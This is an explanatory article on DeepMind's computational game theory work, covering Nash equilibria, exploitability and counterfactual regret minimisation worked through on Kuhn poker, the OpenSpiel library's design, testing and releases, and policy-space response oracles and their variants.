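# Computational game theory at DeepMind, from OpenSpiel to Stratego, and its use for strategic AI agents

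## What do these tools compute, and how is success measured?

Computational game theory is the branch of computer science that looks for algorithms that can find good strategies in games. A game is any situation with fixed rules in which each participant's result depends on what the others do, such as an auction or a hand of poker. Since 2017, researchers at DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence laboratory in London, have built a family of these algorithms, along with software for running and comparing them. Their programs play poker and the board games Stratego and Scotland Yard, all games in which players hide information from one another. Other researchers have since applied the same tools to language models that negotiate or bluff. Most of these algorithms approximate the same mathematical object, the Nash equilibrium, and researchers score them with a single number, exploitability.

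### Games and policies

In the simplest kind of game, called a normal-form game, all players choose one action at the same time, and a table lists what each player then receives. Rock-paper-scissors is an example. The table below gives the row player's payoffs; the column player receives the same number with the sign reversed.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
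| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

That reversal makes the game zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. In a general-sum game, the payoffs don't have to add up to zero, so both players can gain or both can lose, as in most bargaining.

Poker does not fit comfortably in a table, because the players move in turn and learn things along the way. An extensive-form game represents it as a tree instead. Each node is a position, each branch an action, chance has nodes of its own (the deal, a roll of the dice), and the payoffs stand at the tips. If a player does not know everything that has happened so far, the game has imperfect information, and the tree needs one more ingredient. All positions that look the same to the player who must move form an information set, and the player has to treat them alike. A policy is then a rule giving the probability of each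 action at every information set. (Game theorists mostly say "strategy" for this, and the DeepMind papers mix the two words.)

Simultaneous moves are a case of hidden information. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) point out in *OpenSpiel*, the paper on DeepMind's software library of games, that rock-paper-scissors becomes a turn-based game if the first player writes down a choice and lays it face down before the second player chooses.

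A good small example of the real thing is Kuhn poker, which one can solve by hand and which still involves bluffing. The deck has three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each of two players puts one chip in the pot and draws a card that only that player sees. Then they take turns to pass or to bet one more chip, and the hand ends in one of five ways:

| First player | Second player | First player again | Result |
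|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | | higher card wins 1 |
| pass | bet | pass | second player wins 1 |
| pass | bet | bet | higher card wins 2 |
| bet | pass | | first player wins 1 |
| bet | bet | | higher card wins 2 |

Passing in response to a bet is called folding, and betting in response to a bet is called calling. The first player decides at the start, and again if a pass is followed by a bet. The second player decides after the first player's pass or bet. In each of these four situations, the player may hold any of three cards, which makes 12 information sets. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) gives the same count. Each information set contains two positions, one for each card the opponent might have.

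### Why hidden information calls for randomising

A best response is a policy that earns the most against fixed policies of the other players. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by deviating alone. Chess, where both sides see the whole board, has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Games with hidden information usually have no such equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, where players choose without seeing each other's move, any fixed choice can be beaten, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability one third.

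Kuhn poker shows where such fractions come from. Suppose the first player holds the 2, has passed, and now faces a bet. The second player has either the 3, and bets it every time, or the 1, in which case the bet is a bluff. Folding costs one chip. Calling wins two chips from a bluffer and loses two to the 3. If the second player never bluffs, the first player can safely fold the 2, and the 3 earns nothing extra by betting. If the second player always bluffs, calling breaks even on average, which beats losing a chip, and each bluff that runs into a call costs two chips where a quiet pass would have cost one. In between lies a bluffing rate *b* at which calling and folding are worth the same:

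$$\frac{2b-2}{1+b} = -1, \qquad \text{so } b = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The mathematician Harold Kuhn derived that third in 1950 by solving the entire game in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*. At equilibrium, the second player bluffs with the 1 a third of the time after a pass and calls with the 2 a third of the time after a bet. The first player can bet the 3 at the start with any probability γ, as long as they bluff with the 1 with probability γ/3 and call with the 2 with probability γ/3 + 1/3. For every γ, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn thought it plausible that this loss comes from having to act first.

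### Why self-play can go in circles

One way to find good policies is self-play, in which a program plays against itself or its earlier versions and training reinforces whatever wins. This worked very well for Go. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that self-play assumes a version that can beat the latest version can also beat all the ones before it. This assumption is false in rock-paper-scissors. A program that starts with rock learns paper, then scissors, then rock again, beating its previous version each time without getting any better overall.

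Letting the program randomise does not solve this by itself. Some learning methods can only produce deterministic policies, so they cannot represent the right mixture. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly towards higher payoff, can represent it. But Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that the plain form of these methods generally cycles, diverges or behaves chaotically instead of settling on an equilibrium. Much of the work in the following sections consists of different ways to prevent this cycling.

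### NashConv and exploitability

If winning against the previous version proves so little, researchers need a measure that does not depend on the choice of opponent. The usual one asks how much each player could gain by switching to a best response. Write π for the policies of all *n* players, π₋ᵢ for those of everyone except player *i*, and *u*ᵢ for player *i*'s average payoff. Then

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)\Big], \qquad \text{Exploitability}(\pi) = \frac{\text{NashConv}(\pi)}{n}.$$

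Both are zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

If a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the opponent's best response is to always play paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a fifth of them, for an average gain of 0.3 a round. Always playing rock would average 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and always playing scissors 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. If both players use this policy, they average zero against each other, and each could gain 0.3 by switching to always playing paper. The sum of these two gains, NashConv, is 0.6, and their average, exploitability, is 0.3. If both players always choose rock, exploitability is 1, the maximum for this game.

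Published exploitability figures don't all use the same definition. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses "exploitability" for the undivided sum in two-player games, so the same pair of policies would score 0.6 by its convention.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the divided figure is what a worst-case opponent would win per game on average, playing each side half of the time. Finding that opponent's exact strategy requires a pass through the full game tree, which is infeasible for a game the size of Stratego. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, proposed training an opponent instead, with search and reinforcement learning, and measuring its winnings. Their estimate converged to the exact figure in small games, and in large games the trained opponent learned to exploit even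 an agent built with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for chess and Go. Such an estimate can only understate how exploitable an agent is, because a better opponent might win more. Match results against other programs are even weaker evidence because of the rock-paper-scissors problem, where program A beats B and B beats C, but A may still lose to C.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard algorithm for reducing exploitability. In CFR, an action's regret is the payoff it would have brought minus the payoff the player actually got.

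Neller and Lanctot give an example from rock-paper-scissors. A player chooses rock, the opponent chooses paper, and the player loses 1. Rock has regret 0, paper has regret 1 because it would have tied, and scissors has regret 2 because it would have won. Regret matching plays each action with probability proportional to its positive total regret, so the next policy is 0 for rock, 1/3 for paper and 2/3 for scissors. If the player then plays scissors against rock, the new regrets are 1, 2 and 0 in the same order. The totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the next policy is 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6.

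CFR runs this procedure separately at every information set *I* of a larger game. For each action *a* it keeps a running total

$$R^T(I,a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w^t(I)\,\big[v^t(I,a) - v^t(I)\big],$$

where *v*ᵗ(*I*, *a*) is the average payoff from always choosing *a* there in round *t*, *v*ᵗ(*I*) is the average payoff from the current policy, and *w*ᵗ(*I*) is the probability that chance and the opponent would let play get that far if the player were steering towards *I* on purpose. That "if" is the counterfactual part. The next policy is

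$$\pi^{T+1}(I,a) = \frac{\max(R^T(I,a),\,0)}{\sum_{b}\max(R^T(I,b),\,0)},$$

or an even spread over the legal actions when no regret is positive.

In the Kuhn poker example, the first player holds the 2 and faces a bet after passing. In round one every policy is an even mixture. The player holds the 2 a third of the time and the opponent bets half of the time, so *w* is 1/6. The bet is equally likely to come from the 1 or the 3, so calling is worth 0 on average. Folding is worth −1, and the even mixture is worth −1/2. Multiplying each action's advantage over the mixture by *w* gives calling a regret of 1/12 and folding a regret of −1/12, so the first player always calls in round two. By similar arithmetic, the second player always bluffs in round two when holding the 1 after a pass. Both rates are too high, since in equilibrium the second player bluffs one third of the time and the first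 player calls between one third and two thirds of the time.

The policies in individual rounds can keep lurching like this, but their average over all rounds approaches equilibrium. In this average, each round's policy at an information set is weighted by how likely the player was to get there. Neller and Lanctot call this the thing people most often misunderstand about CFR. Average regret explains why the averages converge. A player's average regret over the whole game is the extra payoff per round that the best single policy would have earned against everything the opponent played. That policy would earn the same payoff per round against the opponent's average policy as against all the past policies in turn. When the two players' average regrets are added in a zero-sum game, the payoffs they actually received cancel, leaving the total the two players could win by each playing a best response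 to the other's average policy. This total is the NashConv of the two average policies, so if both average regrets are below ε, NashConv is below 2ε.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that regret matching at each information set keeps overall average regret after T rounds at or below a constant divided by √T, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The constant grows with the number of information sets. They tested the method on a simplified version of two-player limit Texas hold'em with about 1.65 trillion positions. After two billion rounds, which took under 14 days on four processors, a worst-case opponent confined to the simplified game could win 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths.

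A drawback of averaging is that it includes the nearly random early rounds. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the code of CFR in search of better variants. The most important change in the resulting algorithm was to leave the first 500 rounds out of the average. Averaging is also awkward when the policy is a neural network rather than a table, which is a large part of the appeal of methods whose latest policy converges without averaging.

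### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least a fixed average payoff, the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021), in *Student of Games*, call this "perfect defence". The players don't need to coordinate on the same equilibrium, because any equilibrium policy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other. The value may favour one seat, as it does in Kuhn poker, but if the players swap seats, the advantage evens out and an equilibrium player cannot lose on average. An equilibrium policy does not necessarily win by as much as possible. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with equal probability averages zero even against an opponent who always plays rock. In poker, an equilibrium player does gain chips from an opponent's mistakes, but a policy aimed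 at those particular mistakes would gain more.

Outside this class of games, the guarantee fails even for players who have computed an equilibrium exactly. Suppose two people want to spend an evening together, but one prefers a film and the other a football match. Their payoffs are 2 and 1 at the film, 1 and 2 at the match, and nothing if they go separately. Going to the film together and going to the match together are both equilibria, but if each person plays their part of the equilibrium they prefer, they end up apart and get nothing. In a third equilibrium, each chooses their favourite with probability 2/3 and gets 2/3 on average, which is worse for both than either joint outing. NashConv is zero at all three equilibria, so it can't be used to choose among them.

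Adding players causes the same trouble, even when they share no interests. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the six-player poker program Pluribus, illustrate it with a game in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Each of the infinitely many even spacings is an equilibrium, so players who each compute one independently will probably not end up evenly spaced. Equilibria also become harder to compute. For two-player zero-sum games given as a table, an algorithm can find an equilibrium in time polynomial in the table's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player general-sum games. Zero-sum games with three or more players are at least as hard, because any two-player general-sum game becomes zero-sum if we add a dummy player whose payoff cancels the sum of the other two.

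CFR is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in these settings, although its average regret still falls. That may be enough in practice. Brown and Sandholm computed the core of Pluribus with a variant of CFR, aimed to beat people rather than to find an equilibrium, and defeated elite professionals at six-player poker. Players have little room to cooperate in that game, so it is less clear that the result carries over to games in which they need to settle on the same equilibrium.

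### The systems in order

- **2017:** policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which build up a population of policies by repeatedly training best responses to mixtures of the existing ones.
- **2019:** α-Rank, a way of ranking policies that copes with rock-paper-scissors cycles.
- **2019:** OpenSpiel, the shared library of games and algorithms.
- **2021:** Student of Games, a single algorithm for chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard.
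- **2022:** DeepNash, which learned Stratego through self-play with regularisation, a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

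## What is OpenSpiel, and how is a game solved in it?

OpenSpiel is an open-source library of games and game-playing algorithms that DeepMind released in August 2019. Lanctot and 26 colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the University of Alberta wrote it to encourage research on learning methods that work across many types of game. They hoped it would do for this field what a shared set of Atari video games had done for single-player reinforcement learning.

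By October 2019 OpenSpiel had 33 games and 26 algorithms. The games ranged from chess, Go and backgammon to small poker variants, a sealed-bid auction and the cooperative card game Hanabi. OpenSpiel's *Available algorithms* now lists more than 50 algorithms. A tutorial by Gambit, an older software project for computing equilibria, prints the names of about 120 registered games, though some are wrappers that modify another game. Stratego and Scotland Yard are not among them, so anyone who wants to rerun DeepMind's experiments on either has to program the game first.

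The developers wrote the games in C++, which runs fast, and most of the learning algorithms in Python, which is easier to change. They prefer simple code to fast code and avoid relying on other software where they can. They intend the algorithms as reference versions for researchers to read, check and adapt.

### Games, states and information states

OpenSpiel represents a game mainly through two kinds of object. A Game object holds the facts that stay fixed, such as the number of players, the highest and lowest possible scores, and whether players move in turn. A State object represents one position in a single play of the game. A program starts by getting the opening State from the Game. It then gets a list of legal actions from the State, applies one, and repeats these two steps until the game is over. Because every game uses the same few calls, a researcher can often move an algorithm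 from Kuhn poker to another game by changing only the game's name.

Each State has a history, the full sequence of actions so far, and together the histories form the game tree. Kuhn poker's tree has 58 nodes: 4 where chance deals a card, 24 where a player decides, and 30 where the game ends. A table of the same game would be much larger. Each player has six information sets with two actions in each, which makes 2⁶ = 64 deterministic policies, so the table would have 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, one for each pair of policies.

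OpenSpiel treats chance as an extra player with a fixed policy. In poker, the opening State has no cards, and chance then deals one card per step. At each deal, the State lists the possible cards and their probabilities. An algorithm can draw one card at random, as an ordinary simulation would, or go through all of them and compute an exact average. The basic form of CFR and the calculation of exact exploitability both require exact averages.

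A State contains everything that has happened, including both players' cards. But a player's policy may depend only on what that player knows, so the State can also produce an information state for each player, in two formats. One is a string. OpenSpiel numbers Kuhn's cards from 0 to 2, so "1pb" describes a player who holds the middle card after a pass and a bet. CFR uses the string to look up a row in its table of regrets. Two positions with the same string share a row, so the player has the same strategy in both. The string has to include everything the player has seen and done, because CFR's convergence guarantee assumes that players forget nothing.

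The other format is a tensor, a list of numbers that a neural network can take as input. In two-player Kuhn poker it has 11 entries, all 0 or 1. Two identify the observing player, three give that player's card and six record the betting.

When players move simultaneously, one step through the game tree contains an action from each player. CFR expects one player to move at a time, so OpenSpiel has a wrapper that converts such games into a sequence of turns. The wrapper hides each choice from the players who have yet to choose, as in the face-down version of rock-paper-scissors. Lanctot and colleagues also kept the simultaneous form, partly because dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of a game, can solve some simultaneous games but not imperfect-information games in general.

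### Solving Kuhn poker

OpenSpiel's *open_spiel Documentation* (2026) includes a short program that plays one hand of Kuhn poker. Chance draws the cards at random, and each player simply takes the first action on the list, which is to pass. One possible hand goes like this:

| Who acts | Options | Action |
|---|---|---|
| chance | card 0, 1 or 2, each with probability 1/3 | deals card 2 to the first player |
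| chance | card 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2 | deals card 0 to the second player |
| first player | pass or bet | pass |
| second player | pass or bet | pass |

The hand is over, and the returns are 1 for the first player and −1 for the second.

Solving the game takes only a few more lines. This program runs 1,000 rounds of CFR, then prints the exploitability of the average policy and the payoff each player gets when both use it:

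```python
import pyspiel
from open_spiel.python.algorithms import cfr, expected_game_score, exploitability

kuhn = pyspiel.load_game("kuhn_poker")
solver = cfr.CFRSolver(kuhn)
for _ in range(1000):
    solver.evaluate_and_update_policy()

average = solver.average_policy()
print(exploitability.exploitability(kuhn, average))
print(expected_game_score.policy_value(kuhn.new_initial_state(), [average, average]))
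```

The library comes with a similar script, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts a copy. The script runs 100 rounds by default and prints the exploitability after the first round and every tenth round after that.

The first number should be about 0.458, which one can check by hand. After one round, the average policy is still an even mixture of passing and betting everywhere. Against an opponent who plays like that, a first player who responds as well as possible averages 1.5 chips with the highest card, 0.5 with the middle one and −0.5 with the lowest, or 1/2 overall. The same calculation for the second player gives 5/12. Exploitability is the average of the two:

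$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{5}{12}\right)=\frac{11}{24}\approx 0.458.$$

If the script prints 0.917 instead, it is printing NashConv. From there the numbers should fall towards zero, though not necessarily at every step.

The two payoffs should be close to −0.056 and 0.056, because the value of Kuhn poker is −1/18 for the first player. The first player's payoff can differ from −1/18 by at most twice the printed exploitability, which falls as CFR converges.

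Comparing the policies themselves is harder because the first player has many equilibrium policies, so two correct solvers may bet the highest card at very different rates. A better check is whether the first player bets the lowest card a third as often as the highest. The second player's bluffing and calling rates should both approach a third.

### How errors show

If exploitability levels off well above zero, something is wrong with the algorithm or with what the researcher is measuring. An easy mistake is to measure CFR's latest policy instead of its average policy. A best response can't earn less than the policy it replaces, so a clearly negative exploitability points to a bug in the best-response calculation or the payoffs.

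Mistakes in the game itself are harder to spot. Suppose a programming error put the opponent's card into the information-state string. CFR would still converge, and exploitability would still fall to zero, because the best response would also use the leaked card. But CFR would be solving a different game. With both cards visible, nobody can bluff and the higher card always wins one chip, so the first player's average payoff would be 0. Only comparing this with the known value of −1/18 would reveal the error.

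Testing on Kuhn poker won't catch every bug either. Release notes reposted by the package tracker Safety include a fix to how Deep CFR, a neural-network version of CFR, sampled chance events with unequal probabilities. In Kuhn poker, all the cards that can be dealt at a given step are equally likely, so a test on that game alone would probably have missed the error. The same notes list a convergence problem in another neural algorithm as a known issue.

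Anyone who adds a game to OpenSpiel is asked to save a recording of one random playthrough for regression testing. Automatic tests then replay it and compare the output with the recording. This catches accidental changes to a game, but not mistakes that predate the recording.

Gambit offers a more independent check. Its users can import small games from OpenSpiel and compute equilibria with separate code. This would expose a faulty solver, but not an error in the rules, which would be imported with the game. In its tutorial, Gambit computes an equilibrium of Tiny Hanabi, a cooperative game with two turns, and compares it with the play of two agents that learned over 30,000 games in OpenSpiel. In one run, the agents' moves matched the equilibrium and earned 10 points each. In another, the first agent to move chose a different action from the one in Gambit's equilibrium, and both agents still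 earned 10. As in the film-or-football example, there can be several equilibria, so a mismatch with one of them doesn't prove that the learning failed.

Games can also travel from Gambit to OpenSpiel. Gambit warns, however, that OpenSpiel's reinforcement-learning algorithms can't train on game trees imported this way.

### How well do the algorithms work?

The developers give every algorithm and game one of three labels: thoroughly tested, lightly tested, or known problems. For many, but not necessarily all, of the entries labelled "thoroughly tested", they checked the results against known values or reproduced published ones. CFR, PSRO and α-Rank all have this label. The only algorithm labelled as having known problems is neural replicator dynamics, a policy-gradient method based on an evolutionary rule in which actions that earn more than average become more frequent. OpenSpiel's *Available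 games* lists known issues with the board game Quoridor and with Reconnaissance Blind Chess, in which players can't see the opponent's pieces.

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, Walton and Lisy (2021) checked the algorithms of version 0.2.0 more systematically. The default settings mostly suited Kuhn poker, but the papers that introduced the algorithms often reported results on harder games, so users could not easily tell whether an implementation was correct. Walton and Lisy tried to reproduce the published exploitability figures, mostly on Kuhn poker and on Leduc poker, a slightly larger game with six cards and two betting rounds.

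| Algorithm | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | minimises regret at each information set | reproduced with default settings |
| Fictitious play | best-responds to the opponent's average past policy | reproduced with default settings |
| Regression CFR | a network predicts regrets instead of reading them from a table | beat the original after a change of learning rate |
| Deep CFR | networks learn from sampled parts of the game tree | slightly better than the published result |
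| Neural fictitious self-play | fictitious play with neural networks | matched, with settings from a later paper |
| Exploitability descent | improves a policy against its own best-responding opponent | matched on Kuhn poker; the network version failed on Leduc poker and the bidding game Goofspiel |
| Three policy-gradient methods | adjust action probabilities towards higher payoff | similar final exploitability, different learning curves |
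| PSRO | trains best responses to mixtures of existing policies | similar overall, but not an exact match for each meta-solver, the procedure that sets the mixture |
| Neural replicator dynamics | see above | much better than the defaults, slightly short of the original |

Walton and Lisy read many of the target figures off published graphs, so small differences may not mean much. The failure of exploitability descent was more serious. The version that stores its policy in a table converged on the harder games, but the neural network version gave inconsistent results and sometimes did not improve at all. They suspected that the code needed several learning steps between recalculations of the best response, but left that change for later. OpenSpiel still labels the algorithm thoroughly tested.

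Many of the successes required an extensive search for good settings. The policy-gradient methods, for example, depended heavily on how many times the program updated its payoff estimates before each change to the policy. If someone uses OpenSpiel to show that a new algorithm beats an old one, the old one may lose only because nobody tuned it.

### Releases since 2025

The library has changed considerably since that check. In 2019 most of its neural-network algorithms used TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. In version 1.6, released on 30 May 2025, the developers marked the TensorFlow algorithms as unmaintained. They also removed R-NaD, the learning algorithm behind DeepNash. OpenSpiel (2025) records the removal but gives no reason. Running DeepMind's R-NaD code in OpenSpiel now requires an earlier release.

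Other additions relate to language models. According to OpenSpiel's *Releases*, version 1.5 expanded a game in which players chat and added an example that applies a voting-based ranking method to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Version 1.6 added another voting-based ranking method.

Lanctot and colleagues published OpenSpiel 1.6.11 on 5 January 2026. Like most releases after 1.6, it was a staging release for version 2.0, made in conjunction with the Kaggle Game Arena, where language models play games against each other. On the *Releases* page, the developers credit the Game Arena team with helping to improve the design of the core interface. Version 2.0 had not appeared on Python's package index by the start of May 2026, when the newest version there was 1.6.13, according to DepScope's *open-spiel* (2026).

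### Limits

OpenSpiel is slow on large games. Basic CFR goes through the entire game tree in every round, which is fast with 58 nodes but impractical for full-sized poker, and running it in Python slows it further. Calculating exact exploitability for larger games takes specialised code. The library's version of AlphaZero can handle Connect Four, but its developers did not design it to reach superhuman strength at chess or Go. For general-sum games, the solvers for randomised equilibria should cope with a few dozen actions but may fail with many more, according to a comment in the example code, and even Kuhn poker has 64 actions per player in table form.

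A more basic limit is that someone has to write the whole game as a program, with every legal action, chance probability and payoff. That is easy for poker. For a real negotiation, a researcher would have to decide which offers are possible and how much each side values them, and any equilibrium would be an equilibrium of that simplified game. OpenSpiel also represents each action as a single whole number, with no easy way to build an action out of parts, such as a price and a delivery date. The developers list this among the things they want help improving.

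Algorithms that learn from sampled games, including PSRO, don't have to visit every node of the tree, but they still need a simulator that can play the game from start to finish many thousands of times.

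## How do policy-space response oracles build a policy from a population?

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a method for finding strong policies in games that are too large to search in full. It keeps a population of policies for each player and adds new ones each round, each trained to beat a mixture of the existing ones. Lanctot and colleagues introduced it in 2017. According to the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024), algorithms inspired by PSRO later achieved the best results of their time in the video game StarCraft and in Barrage Stratego, a smaller form of Stratego.

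### One round at a time

Each player starts with a single policy, usually one that acts at random. PSRO then repeats four steps:

1. Play every combination of the players' policies many times and enter the average payoffs in a table. This table is the meta-game. Its rows and columns are whole policies instead of single actions.
2. Run a meta-solver on the table. It gives each policy a weight, which is the probability of choosing that policy.
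3. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the weighted population.
4. Add the new policies and go back to step 1, where only the combinations that include a new policy still need simulating.

The "oracle" is the procedure that produces the new policy in step 3, which in the original version is deep reinforcement learning. At the start of each training game, the program draws an opponent policy according to the weights and uses it until the game ends. The opponents don't learn during this training, so the new policy faces a fixed environment, and any standard single-agent learning algorithm can train it.

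PSRO outputs a weighted population of policies rather than a single network. To play a game, one draws a policy at random according to the weights and follows it to the end.

Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start with a population that contains only rock, and the meta-solver computes a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game.

| Round | Population | Weights | Best response | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
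| 1 | rock | rock 1 | paper | 2 |
| 2 | rock, paper | rock 0, paper 1 | scissors | 2 |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 each | nothing does better | 0 |

In round 1, each player could gain 1 by switching from rock to paper, so NashConv is 2. In round 2, paper beats rock, so all the weight goes to paper. Each player could now gain 1 by switching to scissors, so NashConv is still 2. It drops to zero only when the third policy, scissors, is added.

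If no best response does better than the current mixture, the mixture is an equilibrium of the full game as well as of the meta-game. This test is less conclusive in a large game, because reinforcement learning may fail to find a better policy even when one exists.

### Choosing the opponents

Several older algorithms are PSRO with a particular meta-solver. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives iterated best response, which in rock-paper-scissors would answer scissors with rock and repeat the same cycle as self-play. If every policy gets equal weight, PSRO becomes fictitious play. With rock and paper weighted equally, the best response is paper, which wins half the time and never loses, so fictitious play adds a second copy of paper before it adds scissors.

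Double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003, is the version in the table above, with two players and a Nash equilibrium as the weights. In a finite game it always reaches an equilibrium, because there are only finitely many policies to add. PSRO has the same guarantee as long as training keeps finding improvements where they exist.

In practice people stop long before that, and then equilibrium weights have a drawback. They are often zero for most of the population. A new policy never meets the opponents with zero weight during training, and may play badly against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore proposed a meta-solver that keeps every policy in use. It starts from the replicator dynamics, in which a policy's weight grows if the policy earns more than average:

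$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = x_k\left[(Ay)_k - x^{\top}Ay\right].$$

Here *x*ₖ is the weight on a player's *k*-th policy, *y* holds the other player's weights, and *A* is the player's payoff table in the meta-game. The bracket is policy *k*'s expected payoff minus the player's average payoff. After each small step, the solver adjusts the weights so that none is below γ divided by the number of policies. With ten policies and γ = 0.4, every policy keeps at least 4% of the weight. Other researchers have used α-Rank, the 2019 ranking method, as the meta-solver instead.

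### The 2017 experiments

Lanctot and colleagues first set out to measure how badly agents overfit to the partners they train with. They used laser tag on a small grid, where two agents see only part of the map and each scores a point for hitting the other twice with a beam. An agent hit twice returns to a starting position but loses no points. In independent reinforcement learning, the standard approach, both agents learn at once and each treats the other as part of its environment.

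"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" describes an experiment that repeated the same training several times with different random seeds, then paired agents from different runs. All the agents had trained in identical conditions, so a drop in score had to come from the change of partner. The paper calls this effect joint-policy correlation and measures it as the share of the combined score lost when agents play with partners from other runs instead of the ones they trained with.

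| Map | Independent agents: partners | Strangers | Loss | Population-trained agents: partners | Strangers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small2 | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% | 28.2 | 26.6 | 6% |
| small3 | 23.1 | 9.1 | 63% | 27.0 | 23.5 | 8% |
| small4 | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% | 18.7 | 15.9 | 15% |

On the largest map, independently trained agents scored almost three quarters less with agents they had not trained with than with their training partners. Training against a population nearly tripled the score between agents that had not trained together.

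The population-trained agents in this table came from deep cognitive hierarchies, a parallel approximation of PSRO from the same paper. It fixes the number of levels in advance, here ten, and trains a policy for every player and level at the same time. Each policy trains against a mixture of slightly out-of-date copies of the other players' policies at its own level and below. Training in parallel saves a lot of time because plain PSRO has to finish each round before starting the next.

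The benefit also depends on the game. In two other grid games, where agents collect apples or reach a destination, strangers did almost as well as partners even with independent training, so there was little overfitting to fix. Population training lowered the scores in both games. In the destination game, the score between partners fell from 109 to 90.

Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO and its parallel version with neural fictitious self-play on Leduc poker. Both versions of PSRO reduced NashConv faster at first, then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended up closer to equilibrium. This is probably because PSRO randomises by picking a complete policy before the cards are dealt, whereas neural fictitious self-play learns an average policy with separate probabilities for each decision, including those late in a hand.

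The ranking reversed against fixed opponents, with the population methods winning more from a random player and from policies computed with 500 rounds of CFR. Their best responses had trained specifically to exploit other policies' mistakes, and Lanctot and colleagues suggest that they gave up some precision to do so.

### When adding a policy makes things worse

In the rock-paper-scissors example, NashConv failed to improve in round 2. It can also rise. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024) give an example with three policies in *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. These payoffs to the row player reproduce their numbers:

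| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| **C** | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If both players start with A, each can gain 1 by switching to B, so NashConv is 2. PSRO adds B, which beats A and gets all the weight. But C beats B by 2, so NashConv rises to 4. If C beat B by 100, NashConv would be 200. Stopping PSRO at this point would leave a more exploitable policy than the one it started with.

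The meta-solver's weakness is that it accounts only for opponents already in the population. McAleer and colleagues' anytime double oracle instead computes each player's weights against an opponent who can use any policy in the game. With A and B available, the safest mixture is two thirds A and one third B. B and C each win an average of 2/3 against it, so NashConv falls from 2 to 4/3.

Computing this exactly is as impractical as computing exact exploitability, so anytime PSRO, the version for large games, approximates it. An opponent trains continually against a player's mixture while the mixture's weights shift towards whichever policies do best against that opponent. At the end of the round, the trained opponent joins the other player's population. If each of these contests is solved to within ε and the best responses are exact, NashConv can't rise by more than 2ε from one round to the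 next. Real training doesn't find exact best responses, and in a small version of the game Battleship, the results of anytime PSRO varied more than those of ordinary PSRO.

Bighashdel and colleagues relay the objection to the usual comparison that if a population never loses policies, its best mixture can't get worse, whichever meta-solver chose the new policies. In the example above, the mixture of A and B was also available to ordinary PSRO, which didn't select it. So anytime PSRO's smoother curve may show only that it chooses better weights, not that it adds better policies. Evaluating all populations with the same meta-solver would separate the two effects.

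Better weights don't help with games whose equilibrium needs a very large number of policies. McAleer and colleagues tested a version of rock-paper-scissors with 50 actions, in which the equilibrium is to play all of them equally often. PSRO usually adds deterministic policies, so it has to add all 50 before it can represent that equilibrium. Poker has far too many deterministic policies for PSRO to add them all.

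Self-play PSRO adds two policies in each round, the usual best response and a randomised policy. The opponent trains against the current mixture, which includes a new policy that is training against the opponent at the same time. This policy keeps changing as the opponent changes, and the algorithm adds its average over the round to the population. Averaging serves the same purpose as in CFR. The new policy learns from games that the opponent has to play anyway, so it needs extra computation but no extra games.

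In tests on Leduc poker, small Battleship, Liar's Dice and a four-round version of rock-paper-scissors, self-play PSRO reduced NashConv much faster than the other two methods, often from the first round. But it isn't guaranteed to stay ahead, and McAleer and colleagues found that it tends to level off at a higher NashConv than anytime PSRO, because the weights are harder to learn while one of the policies keeps changing. They suggest switching to anytime PSRO after a while, but give no rule for when to switch.

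Another approach, extensive-form double oracle, changes the meta-game. It builds a small game tree from the actions that the population uses and solves it with CFR. Players can then randomise separately at each decision and combine parts of different policies, so the method can need exponentially fewer policies than one where players choose a single policy at the start of the game.

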